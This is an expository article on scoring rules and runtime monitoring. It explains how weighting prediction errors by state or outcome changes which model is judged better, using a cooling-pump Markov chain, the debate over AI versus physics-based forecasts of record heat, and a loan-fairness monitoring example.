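# Weighting prediction errors by their stakes when monitoring learned systems

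## Prediction errors, scores and stakes

Runtime monitoring means checking a system while it operates, in addition to testing it before release. One kind of monitor compares a model's predictions of how a system will behave with what the system then does. The model may be learned from data or written by hand. Sometimes the model is itself the learned system being monitored, as with a weather forecaster. In other cases it describes something else, such as a lending process or a robot.

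The comparison matters because people rely on conclusions drawn from the model. In formal verification, for example, engineers prove that a model meets a specification, such as staying out of unsafe states. The proof carries over to the real machine only if the machine and the model behave alike. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposed a monitor that tests this assumption during operation. "Alignment" here means agreement between a model's predictions and a system's behaviour, not agreement with human values. An alignment score measures this agreement, and lower scores mean closer agreement.

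### What the monitor records

Many such models are Markov chains. A Markov chain has a set of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there.

A hypothetical cooling pump reports once a minute whether it is in the routine state, running normally, or in the critical state, overheating. Each minute, it enters the critical state with probability 0.004 if it is in the routine state, and recovers with probability 0.396 if it is in the critical state. Over a long run, the pump spends 99% of its minutes in the routine state and 1% in the critical state, because at those shares the entries into the critical state (0.99 × 0.004) balance the recoveries (0.01 × 0.396).

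At each step the model gives a distribution over the next state. The pump moves, the monitor observes the new state, and a scoring rule turns the forecast and the observation into a number. The monitor then updates a running average of these numbers.

In the method of Henzinger and colleagues, the monitor receives forecasts and observed states. It cannot compare the forecasts with the true distributions that produced those states, because nobody has access to these distributions. One minute of data is weak evidence of a forecast's accuracy. If the model gave recovery a 40% chance and the pump stayed hot, the forecast may still have been almost exactly right. The monitor therefore estimates the average expected score, which is the score the forecasts would receive on average under the true distributions. The method also works for systems that are not Markov chains, since it lets the next state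 depend on the whole past.

### The Brier score

A widely used scoring rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was looking for a way to grade forecasters that would not tempt them into "playing the system", that is, announcing something other than what they believed. For a forecast that gives probability q_j to each outcome j, the Brier score is

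Σ_j (q_j − o_j)²

where o_j is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for all the others. The score runs from 0, for a forecaster who was certain and right, to 2, for one who was certain and wrong. If a model gives the pump a 0.996 chance of recovering and the pump stays hot, the score for that minute is 0.996² + 0.996², or about 1.98. (For yes-or-no events many authors count only one of the two outcomes, which halves every figure.)

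Other scoring rules can reward a forecaster for announcing a probability they don't believe. Suppose the true chance of rain is 30% and the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast q and the result, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0. The expected penalty is then 0.3 + 0.4q, which is smallest at q = 0, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% does best by announcing 0%. A scoring rule is proper if this cannot happen. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a rule as proper if no forecast has a lower expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher one. Some of the literature reverses the scale so that higher scores are better, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) do in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

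A line of algebra shows that the Brier score is strictly proper. If an event has true probability p and the forecast is q, the expected score over both outcomes is

2p(1 − p) + 2(p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, call the second term the excess score, which is the forecast's expected score minus the expected score of the true distribution. With more than two outcomes, the excess Brier score is the squared Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities (*Minimum scoring rule inference*, 2014). An error of 0.1 on a two-outcome event gives an excess Brier score of 0.02, and an error of 0.6 gives 0.72.

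### Why a raw score needs a reference

The first term, 2p(1 − p), makes raw scores hard to interpret. It is zero only when the outcome is certain, so even the true distribution scores above zero when the outcome is uncertain. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, examines the consequences for clinical prediction, using the one-outcome form of the score. A perfect forecast of a 50% risk has an expected score of 0.25, and a perfect forecast of a 10% risk has 0.09. If the true risk rises from 10% to 20% and the forecast follows it perfectly, the expected score worsens by 0.07, while a forecasting error of 0.1 worsens it by only 0.01.

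Comparing scores from different populations can therefore be misleading. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect predictions for a smoking data set had a median score of 0.168, while predictions for another data set, all biased upwards by 0.1, had a median of 0.064. Because lower scores are better, comparing the two would favour the biased predictions.

The usual remedy is to compare the score with that of a reference model, a second model that forecasts the same events. Brier did this for ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had announced 30% every time would have scored a worse 0.42, so the real forecasts showed some skill. For a Markov chain, Henzinger and colleagues suggest a reference that gives every state the same probability, or one that spreads its probability evenly over only the states that can come next.

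Scoring a reference model on the same data also removes the unknown first term. The true distribution is the same for both models, so the term cancels when the monitor subtracts one average score from the other, and the difference in expected scores equals the difference in excess scores. The monitor can estimate this difference without knowing the true probabilities. How many observations it needs depends on how wrong the model is. Henzinger and colleagues tested their comparison on eight benchmark Markov chains, with the true chain as the reference. When they replaced each transition probability by its reciprocal and rescaled, so that unlikely moves became likely, the monitor decided in favor of the true chain after 29 to 52 observations on average. When they added only mild noise, the monitor had reached no decision on three of the eight chains after 1,000 steps.

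### Why errors of the same size have different stakes

The measures described so far treat an error about a harmless event the same as an error about a disaster. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, quote the meteorologist Allan Murphy: "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value." On this view a forecast gains its value by influencing decisions, which range from a commuter's choice to carry an umbrella to a governor's choice to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. An error of 0.1 has the same excess Brier score in both cases, but it can do far more harm in the second.

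Some harms are also permanent. An average treats steps as interchangeable, so many good predictions make up for a bad one. This is reasonable if a pump recovers, but much less so if it burns out. A Markov chain can contain a set of states that the system never leaves after entering, and a proof of safety may depend on such a set being safe. If the real system can leave the set, the guarantee fails, however accurate the model is everywhere else.

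Finally, a prediction error may change no decision at all. Dawid and Musio show that virtually any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule: let the forecast pick the action that looks best, then charge the forecast with the loss from that action. Suppose an umbrella costs 0.3 units of bother to carry and getting wet costs 1 unit, so that carrying it pays whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30%. If the true chance is 90% and the forecast is 60%, the excess Brier score is 0.18, but the commuter takes the umbrella either way and loses nothing. If the true chance is 35% and the forecast is 25%, the excess Brier score is only 0.02, yet the commuter leaves the umbrella at home and expects to lose an extra 0.05 units. (An even average of such decision-based scores over all thresholds gives back the Brier score, up to scale and a term the forecast cannot affect.)

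### Where weights can enter

A monitor can take account of stakes in two places. A state weight, written α, is the importance of a prediction because of the state in which the model makes it. The monitor fixes it before seeing the outcome, multiplies each score by it, and divides the total by the sum of the state weights so far. This sum, the weighted time, replaces the number of steps:

weighted average = Σ_t α(s_t) · score_t / Σ_t α(s_t)

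A proper score stays proper when it is weighted by state. The weight is constant within each state, and multiplying a score by a positive constant does not change which forecast minimises it. The true distribution therefore remains the best forecast in every state with a positive weight. In a state with weight zero, the model can forecast anything without penalty.

An outcome weight, β, is the importance of a particular outcome or transition. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, motivates such weights by arguing that forecasts matter more for outcomes with a high impact on the people who use them. State weights cannot always express this, because one unexpected move from a given state may be harmless and another fatal.

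Outcome weights need more care, and Allen warns that some choices produce a score that is no longer proper. The obvious choice, multiplying the score by a weight that depends on the outcome, is one of them. Suppose the monitor multiplies the pump's Brier score by 100 whenever the next state is critical and by 1 otherwise. The true chance of entering the critical state from the routine one is 0.4%, but the forecast with the lowest expected score is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.996), or about 29%, so the weighting would reward a model for overstating the risk. Sound methods also change how the score treats the forecast, for instance by reweighting the forecast's probabilities before scoring them. The weighted alignment monitor of Henzinger and colleagues accepts both state weights and outcome weights.

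### Two models of one pump

State weights alone can reverse the verdict on which of two models is better. Suppose we have two models of the pump. Model A is exactly right in the critical state, but in the routine state it overestimates the chance of overheating by 0.1, predicting 0.104 when the true value is 0.004. Model B is exactly right in the routine state, but in the critical state it predicts a 0.996 chance of recovery when the true value is 0.396. An operator who trusts model B would wait for an overheating pump to recover on its own, and more often than not it would still be hot a minute later.

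Model A's excess Brier score is 0.02 in the routine state, which takes up 99% of the steps, so its plain average is 0.0198. Model B's excess is 0.72 in the critical state, which takes up 1%, so its plain average is 0.0072. Model B looks almost three times as good. The raw scores, 0.0325 for Model A and 0.0199 for Model B, give the same order. The true chain would score 0.0127.

Now let a step in the critical state count for more than a step in the routine state:

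| Weight of a critical step (routine step = 1) | Model A, average excess | Model B, average excess | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0198 | 0.0072 | B |
| 2.75 | 0.0195 | 0.0195 | tie |
| 10 | 0.0182 | 0.0661 | A |
| 99 | 0.0100 | 0.3600 | A |

The order of the models reverses when a minute of overheating counts 2.75 times as much as a routine minute (0.0198 / 0.0072). Model A is preferable at any higher weight, so choosing between the models doesn't require deciding whether the weight should be 10 or 50.

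The weight of 2.75 is specific to the Brier score, however. The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to what happened. Under this score, the same two models change places at a weight of about 3.4. All proper scoring rules rank the true distribution best, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that they can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Allen makes the same point about weighted and unweighted versions of one rule. These differences can affect comparisons between models in practical use, because all such models have errors.

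In the last row of the table, a weight of 99 exactly offsets the rarity of the critical state, so the two states have equal influence overall. An unweighted average, like the one in the first row, still weights each state by how often the system visits it. The pump visits the routine state 99 times as often as the critical one, so the routine state has 99 times the influence on that average.

That hidden weight can also change without anyone choosing it. If the pump moves to a hotter building where it overheats 5% of the time, and both models keep the same errors in each state, model A's plain average becomes 0.019 and model B's becomes 0.036. The ranking reverses once the critical state accounts for more than about 2.7% of steps. A plain average from a cool test bench can therefore pick the wrong model for the hot building, even if the test ran for years.

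The same thing happens in training. *Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) observes that programs that learn long-term predictions by updating at every state they visit implicitly give more importance to the states they visit more often. When the model is too simple to be accurate everywhere, it becomes more accurate in common states by becoming less accurate in rare ones. The method in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (Sutton, Mahmood and White, 2015) lets the user set a degree of "interest" in each state, so that a rare state can count for more than its share of visits.

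## Judging AI weather models on record-breaking heat

In 2026, one group of researchers found that physics-based forecasts beat AI forecasts on record-breaking weather, while another found that AI forecasts of record heat were clearly better. Both groups accepted that AI models do well on average, but they disagreed about the rare days when forecasts matter most. Much of the dispute is about how to give those days more weight without rewarding exaggerated forecasts.

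### Multiplying a score by an outcome weight

As the pump example showed, multiplying the Brier score by an outcome weight rewards a model for overstating a risk. A short formula gives the size of the overstatement. Suppose a city has a probability p of breaking its heat record tomorrow, and a monitor multiplies the Brier score by β if the record falls. A forecast of q then has the expected score

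2[βp(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

which is lowest at

q = βp / (βp + 1 − p)

If the true chance of a record is 10% and a record counts 10 times as much as an ordinary day, the best report is 1/1.9, or 53%. A forecaster who honestly reports 10% expects a score of 1.64, while one who reports 53% expects 0.95 (lower is better). If a record counts 100 times as much, the best report rises to 92%.

The problem is not peculiar to the Brier score. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, credit the general result to Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*. Take any proper score and multiply it by a weight w(y) that varies with the outcome y. If the true distribution has density g, the forecast with the lowest expected score has density

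f(y) = w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz

This is the true density multiplied by the weight and rescaled to add up to one.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Many evaluations look only at the days on which an extreme event happened. This gives every other day a weight of zero, so a forecaster scores best by giving the event a probability of 100% whenever it is possible at all. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma and write that under such an evaluation, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy".

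They point out that the public often judges forecasters this way. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter over the lack of warning before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists in 2015.

A simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows how badly scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can mislead. The quantity to forecast is a signal plus noise, with the signal accounting for a third of the variance. One forecaster sees the signal and forecasts it exactly, which is the best possible forecast. Another ignores the signal and always forecasts the long-run average. A third, the "extremist", sees the signal and adds 2.5 to it. Over 10,000 cases, their mean squared errors were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the extremist scored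 better than the first forecaster.

This happens because an extreme outcome is usually part signal and part luck, and nobody can forecast the luck. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast averages 0.67 and the extremist's averages 3.17, which is slightly closer. The effect weakens as the signal gets stronger, and in the same simulation the perfect forecaster scores better even on extreme cases once the noise is small enough. The dilemma should therefore affect one-day weather forecasts less than ten-day forecasts.

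Choosing test cases by the forecast rather than the outcome is a sound way to check whether one forecaster's probabilities are right, but it is less safe for comparing two forecasters. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency that tests two rainfall systems, A and B, on heavy rain of 20 mm or more an hour. The developers of B see A's forecast before they issue their own. If the agency counts the hours in which either system forecasts at least 20 mm, B's developers can bring an hour into the test by raising their forecast to 20 whenever they expect that number to score better than A's. If the agency counts only the hours in which A forecasts at least 20 mm, A's developers can keep an hour out of the test by forecasting 19.9. A system that happens to forecast too much rain or heat gains the same kind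 of advantage by accident.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

The repair starts from a score for whole distributions. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature implies, for every temperature z, a probability F(z) that the thermometer will read z or less. Each of these is a yes-or-no forecast, and the one-outcome form of the Brier score can grade it. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, adds up the grades over all temperatures:

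CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here y is the observed temperature, and 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at or below z and 0 otherwise. Gneiting and Ranjan placed a weight inside the integral, which gives the threshold-weighted CRPS:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

For heat records, w(z) is 1 at or above the old record and 0 below it. The weight depends on z, the temperature that each yes-or-no question is about, and the evaluator chooses the weight before anyone knows y. The weighted score is a sum of proper scores with fixed weights, so it remains proper.

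Suppose the old record is 38 °C, and tomorrow has a 90% chance of reaching 36 °C and a 10% chance of reaching 40 °C. An honest forecast gives exactly these chances, while an alarmist forecast gives 40 °C as a certainty. If the day reaches 40 °C, the honest forecast scores 2 × 0.9² = 1.62 and the alarmist forecast scores 0, where lower is better. If it reaches only 36 °C, the honest forecast scores 2 × 0.1² = 0.02 and the alarmist forecast scores 2. The alarmist forecast therefore scores better on record days alone, but over all days it averages 1.8 and the honest forecast 0.18, because the average includes false alarms.

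The same correction restores the right order in the simulation of Lerch and colleagues:

| Forecaster | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run average | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

However, the threshold-weighted score separates the perfect forecaster from the one who ignores the signal by only 0.001. Leaving out most of the temperature range also removes evidence that could help distinguish them. When Lerch and colleagues tested how often each score could tell a correct forecast from an incorrect one, the unweighted logarithmic score often did better than the weighted scores, even when the focus was on a tail. Statistical theory predicts this if one of the two forecasts is exactly right, because the most powerful test then uses all the data.

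Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, reply that a weighted score serves a different purpose. Someone who cares only about heat above 38 °C has no reason to mark a forecast down for errors at 15 °C. They prove that the threshold-weighted CRPS with a one-sided weight ignores the shape of the forecast below the threshold and is at its best only when the forecast is exactly right above it. (They also give a general recipe that rescales a forecast to the region of interest before scoring it.)

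Taggart extended the idea to single-number forecasts. The resulting score splits the squared error at a threshold. The upper part is zero if both the forecast and the outcome fall below the threshold, and equals the ordinary squared error if both exceed it. Misses and false alarms both add to the score. The best forecast under this score is still the mean of the true distribution.

### Physics ahead on observed records

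*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can forecast weather more extreme than anything in their training data. It compares GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES, the single high-resolution, physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The three AI models are neural networks trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

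They defined a record separately for each cell of a global grid and each calendar month, as a value beyond the 1979–2017 extreme in ERA5. The year 2020 alone yielded 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. (One heatwave produces many of these, since it covers neighbouring cells.)

Over all days in 2020, every AI model except Pangu-Weather forecast temperature more accurately than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). On record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors than all three AI models for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the widest gap at short ones. The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event beat the old record. Zhang explained in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that the models behave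 "as if they had an implicit ceiling" near the most extreme values of their training period. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), co-author Sebastian Engelke concluded that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

Zhang and colleagues added checks against the forecaster's dilemma. In one, they compared HRES with an operational version of GraphCast on events where both models had forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors. This check is weaker than it looks because it leaves out every false alarm that HRES raised alone.

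Another check measured precision, the share of forecast records that then occurred, and recall, the share of observed records that the model had forecast. Shifting each model's forecasts up and down traced the whole trade-off between false alarms and misses. HRES had better precision than GraphCast at the same recall. This result is harder to dismiss because the shifts can compensate for a model's tendency to underpredict extreme heat.

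### A mean compared with a single run

In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) objected in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison is between two different kinds of forecast. GraphCast and its peers learn by minimising squared error, and the forecast that does this is the mean of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather.

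In the city with a 10% chance of 40 °C and a 90% chance of 36 °C, the mean is 36.4 °C. A model that forecasts this mean perfectly will never forecast a record, though one such day in ten sets one. A perfect simulation of a single course of events would show 40 °C one time in ten, so it would forecast the right number of records, though often on the wrong days. Forecasting the mean could therefore explain the AI models' low record counts without a ceiling on the temperatures they can forecast.

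The almost linear growth of the errors isn't strong evidence of a ceiling either. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, even the perfect forecast falls short of an extreme outcome by two thirds of that outcome on average, so its shortfall also grows linearly.

The objection does not fully explain why HRES has smaller errors on records. On the days when the city reaches 40 °C, the mean forecast misses by 3.6 degrees every time. A single run drawn at random from the true distribution misses by 4 degrees nine times in ten, which gives a root mean squared error of 3.8 degrees. A random run always does worse by this measure because it adds its own scatter to the same average shortfall. HRES's advantage must therefore come from something other than its being a single run. It may have better information about the coming day, or it may forecast too high a temperature when heat is possible. Either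 would reduce its errors in an evaluation restricted to hot outcomes.

Figures from Wessel and colleagues are consistent with this. On record days in 2022, HRES was above the average of the European Centre's ensemble of forecasts in more than 80% of cases. A randomly chosen forecast from the ensemble would usually be above that average about half the time.

One way to separate the information in a model's forecasts from its systematic errors is to convert each single-number forecast into probabilities before scoring it. Biegert, Allen and colleagues did this in June for the three AI models and HRES in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026). For each location, they used the temperatures that followed past forecasts to fit a distribution to each forecast value. The only constraint is that a higher forecast must not lead to a lower distribution.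 If 40 °C followed a forecast of 36.4 °C one time in ten, that forecast becomes a 10% chance of 40 °C. They then applied the threshold-weighted CRPS to these distributions and called the resulting score the threshold-weighted potential CRPS.

When every model was scored against ERA5, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for high and low temperature, high and low pressure, wind and rain at all lead times from one to ten days. The ranking of the models barely changed between ordinary weather and extremes. Differences at individual grid points were mostly small. In 93.5% of cases, no model was significantly better than all the others for values beyond the 99th percentile.

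The measure is "potential" because the method fits the translation to the same data on which it then scores the forecasts. It therefore measures how much information a forecast contains, not how well a user could have exploited it at the time. For new records, a user could not have exploited any of that information with this method. A translation fitted to the archive that defines the records contains no temperature above them, so it gives any new record a probability of zero, and all models get identical scores.

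Biegert and colleagues also describe a parallel study, written by three of them with Zhang, that comes close to settling the dispute over single-number forecasts. It compared HRES with versions of three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, on records in 2022, using the same starting data and the same truth for all four. HRES did best when the forecasts were judged only on observed records. Under the potential score, it was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. Under Taggart's score, it came last at longer lead times. Most of the AI models' error came from missed records, while most of HRES's came from false alarms. The study attributes the changes in ranking mainly to forecasts being systematically too low or too high, and less to differences in how well the models tell dangerous days from safe ones.

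HRES's advantage at short lead times still looks real. It remains after the forecasts are converted into probabilities, and the forecaster's dilemma should be weakest at short lead times, where the weather is most predictable.

### Scoring the probability of a record

Newer AI models produce probabilities directly. They generate an ensemble of several dozen forecasts for the same day, and the share of forecasts that break a record is the predicted probability of a record. Zhang and colleagues had expected these models to struggle with records too, because they learn from the same historical data.

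Wessel and colleagues compared two AI weather models, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on forecasts of land temperatures worldwide in 2022, made 12 to 120 hours ahead. They used 1979–2017 data to set a threshold for each grid cell, month and hour of the day, and scored every day, not only days with records. They weighted each cell by its area when averaging, which is a state weight and leaves the scores proper.

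They report a Brier skill score, which is the percentage by which a model's Brier score improves on that of a reference model, here the physics ensemble. They also include a version of the physics ensemble with a statistical correction based on its past errors, since weather services rarely issue raw model output. The skill scores and ratios in the table are for forecasts 72 hours ahead, and the ranges cover all lead times.

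| Forecast | Brier skill for records | Records above every ensemble member | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | 0% (reference) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

Records happened about one and a half times as often as the raw physics ensemble forecast. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature rose above every member of that ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one. The threshold-weighted CRPS, which also scores forecasts of how far temperatures exceed the record, leads to the same conclusion as the Brier score.

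The share of record temperatures that exceeded every ensemble member's forecast is calculated only from days when a record fell, so an ensemble can improve it by forecasting too much heat. The corrected physics ensemble did about as well as the AI models on this measure, but it forecast far too many records and had much lower Brier skill. The claim that the AI ensembles are better therefore rests on the proper scores.

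These results are evidence against the expectation that AI models would fail on record-breaking weather in general, at least for heat a few days ahead. But they cover only one year and one variable, and WeatherGen's advantage on records shrank to 1–2% in Australia and in the southern hemisphere outside the tropics. Temperature changes smoothly over space and time, so there are many cases to count. Wessel and colleagues leave open whether AI models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall, which may have too few cases for such statistics.

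### Which records count as real

All of these scores compare a forecast with what happened, but nobody measured the weather over most of the planet. Researchers therefore use a gridded reconstruction as the truth. One option is ERA5, which has a resolution of about 31 km. Another is HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast, which is a newer estimate at about 9 km.

For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0. Only 317,268 records appeared in both, which is 51% of the ERA5 total and 40% of the HRES-fc0 total. For the milder threshold of the 90th percentile, the corresponding shares were 65% and 75%. A difference of half a degree between two datasets hardly affects an average error, but it can create or erase a record. Wind records also differ between the datasets. In Zhang and colleagues' data for 2020, HRES-fc0 contained more than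 six times as many as ERA5.

The models' ranking depends on which dataset is used as the truth. The skill scores in the table use HRES-fc0. With ERA5 as the truth, the physics ensemble had a better Brier score for records than both AI models at 72 hours, and a worse one at 84 hours. Most of the AI models' losses came from records that exist only in HRES-fc0. WeatherGen and WeatherNext2 had been trained on HRES-fc0 and gave these events a high probability, which counts as a false alarm under ERA5. An older AI model trained only on ERA5 showed the reverse pattern in 2020. It clearly beat the physics ensemble when ERA5 was the truth and came last when HRES-fc0 was.

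This also affects the earlier dispute. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues judged the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, so the set of records differed between them. This standard practice avoids penalizing models for differences between the datasets. HRES still outperformed the operational AI models when Zhang and colleagues judged both against HRES-fc0.

Testing against thermometer readings partly solves this problem. Wessel and colleagues repeated their test at 5,778 weather stations, using each station's own history to define its records. WeatherNext2 improved on the physics ensemble's Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7% and 16%. The models ranked in the same order as before, but by smaller margins. All the forecasts also looked worse against the station data, where 50–52% of records exceeded every forecast in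 the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

They also tried treating the disagreement between the two datasets as random error. They estimated from the data how often one dataset shows a record that the other lacks, and adjusted the Brier score accordingly. With this adjustment, the AI models led whichever dataset served as the truth. But the adjusted score is no longer proper, and it becomes unreliable where the two datasets agree too little, most likely at the highest thresholds.

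## Monitoring a loan model on the states a fairness claim depends on

Unlike weather centres, which can wait for a year of data before they score their forecasts, a runtime monitor has to judge a model while people are relying on it, often for one particular claim. For example, a bank might use a model of its own lending to show how differently it treats two groups of applicants. That model can be badly wrong about who applies for loans and still be right about how the bank treats them. Henzinger and colleagues use a small lending example to test whether a monitor can ignore errors that do not affect the claim.

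In their Markov chain, the next applicant comes from group A with probability 0.8 and from group B with probability 0.2. The bank grants loans to 70% of applicants from group A and 40% of those from group B. The chain returns to its start state when a borrower repays or defaults, or when the bank refuses a loan.

The claim concerns the difference between the two grant rates, here 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, call this measure demographic parity, under which a fair bank has a difference close to 0. They also describe equal opportunity, which compares grant rates only among applicants who would repay. Equal opportunity cannot be calculated from the loan chain, because the chain does not record whether refused applicants would have repaid.

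Suppose the bank's model swaps the two groups' shares, predicting that 20% of applicants come from group A and 80% from group B, but gets both grant rates right. It still gives the correct difference of 0.3 between the grant rates.

### Hidden and observed histories

Henzinger and colleagues define the hidden history as the sequence that pairs each forecast with the real distribution over the next state. The observed history pairs each forecast with the state that occurred. When an applicant from group A arrives after a forecast of 20% A and 80% B, the observed history records that forecast with the outcome A. The hidden history records the same forecast with the real distribution, 80% A and 20% B.

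An alignment score is a function of the hidden history. The one they use is the average expected score. If p_i is the real distribution at step i, q_i the forecast and S the scoring rule, it is

E_t = (1/t) Σ_i 𝔼[S(q_i, X)], with X drawn from p_i

The monitor estimates this by averaging the scores of the states that occurred, S(q_i, x_i), and puts an interval around the result. The intervals must form a confidence sequence, meaning that with a probability the user chooses, such as 95%, every interval in the run contains the true value of E_t for its step. An operator can therefore look at the output after every applicant and stop whenever they like.

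The method needs a bounded scoring rule, which excludes the logarithmic score because it becomes infinite when an outcome occurs that the model gave zero probability. Henzinger and colleagues use the Brier score and the spherical score. The spherical score is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes, with a minus sign so that lower is better.

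The guarantee covers only the run so far. If nobody from group B has applied yet, the score doesn't measure how well the model predicts decisions on group B.

### Updating the average

The monitor stores three numbers: the count of steps, the average score, and a running sum of squared deviations, which determines the width of the interval. When a new state arrives, the monitor scores the forecast and adds one to the count. It adds to the running sum the squared gap between the new score and the old average, and then updates the average itself:

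new average = ((t − 1) × old average + new score) / t

It can then discard the observation. On an Apple M2 Pro, one update took about 197 microseconds when the forecast covered ten possible outcomes and 259 microseconds when it covered a million.

The differential monitor runs the same update on the difference between two models' scores. The tested model is better than the reference on the run so far once the whole interval lies below zero, and the reference is better once the whole interval lies above zero. The comparison is undecided while the interval includes zero.

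Suppose the first two applicants both come from group A, and the bank refuses the first and accepts the second. With the true chain as the reference, the Brier scores are:

| What happened | Probability in the bank's model | Bank's model, score | True chain, score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant from A arrives | 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
| Bank refuses | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Applicant from A arrives | 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.20 |
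| Bank grants | 0.7 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The refusal adds the same 0.98 to both totals, so it has no effect on the difference.

### How fast the monitor reaches a verdict

Henzinger and colleagues tested the differential monitor on eight benchmark chains from the suite of PRISM, a program that computes the probability that a Markov chain satisfies a specification. They gave every state a 1% chance of jumping back to the start, so that no run could get stuck. They then corrupted each chain to make a faulty model, and ran the monitor five times for 1,000 steps against each reference.

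Under the most severe corruption, which made unlikely moves likely, the monitor needed only 41 to 78 observations to detect that the model was worse than a reference that uses no information and so gives every state the same probability.

The milder corruption added a random number between −0.05 and 0.05 to every transition probability, replaced negative results with zero and rescaled. The verdicts against the true chain varied widely, and the size of the chain explains most of the variation. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, list the number of states in each:

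| Benchmark chain | States | Probability left on real moves after the noise | Observations before a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two small test models | 4 each | about 98% | none in 1,000 |
| A die simulated with coin flips | 13 | about 90% | none in 1,000 |
| Leader election protocol | 273 | about 23% | 85 |
| Retransmission protocol | 677 | about 11% | 71 |
| Crowds anonymity protocol, smaller | 726 | about 10% | 105 |
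| NAND multiplexing | 1,728 | about 4% | 84 |
| Crowds anonymity protocol, larger | 8,607 | about 1% | 99 |

The third column follows from the recipe. An impossible move gains 0.0125 on average, because half the random numbers are negative and become zero. The retransmission protocol has about 675 impossible moves from a typical state, so together they gain about 8.4, compared with the total of 1 that the real moves started with. After rescaling, the real moves keep about a tenth of the probability. The noise is mild only on the three smallest chains, where the monitor reached no verdict. It reached verdicts quickly on the other five, which is further evidence that it detects large errors quickly.

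Another corruption, which matters more for rare dangers, raised each probability to the fourth power and rescaled, making likely moves likelier and almost removing unlikely ones. If a state moves on with probability 0.99 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.01, the corrupted model predicts a jump back from that state only about once in 100 million steps. The excess Brier score for this error is only 0.0002. In 1,000 steps, the monitor reached no verdict between this corrupted model and the true chain on any of the eight benchmarks. If the jump were a crash, the model would have put the probability of a crash near zero, and an unweighted comparison would have given no warning.

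Longer runs reduce the problem but do not remove it. Kurečka and colleagues built alarms from the same kinds of scores and ran them for 10,000 steps on these chains, on larger versions of three of the chains, and on several grid worlds. Of the runs in which a monitor given the true probabilities raised an alarm, the alarm that used the spherical score missed 15.8%. Their own design, which learns how to combine several features of the model's predictions, missed 5.0%.

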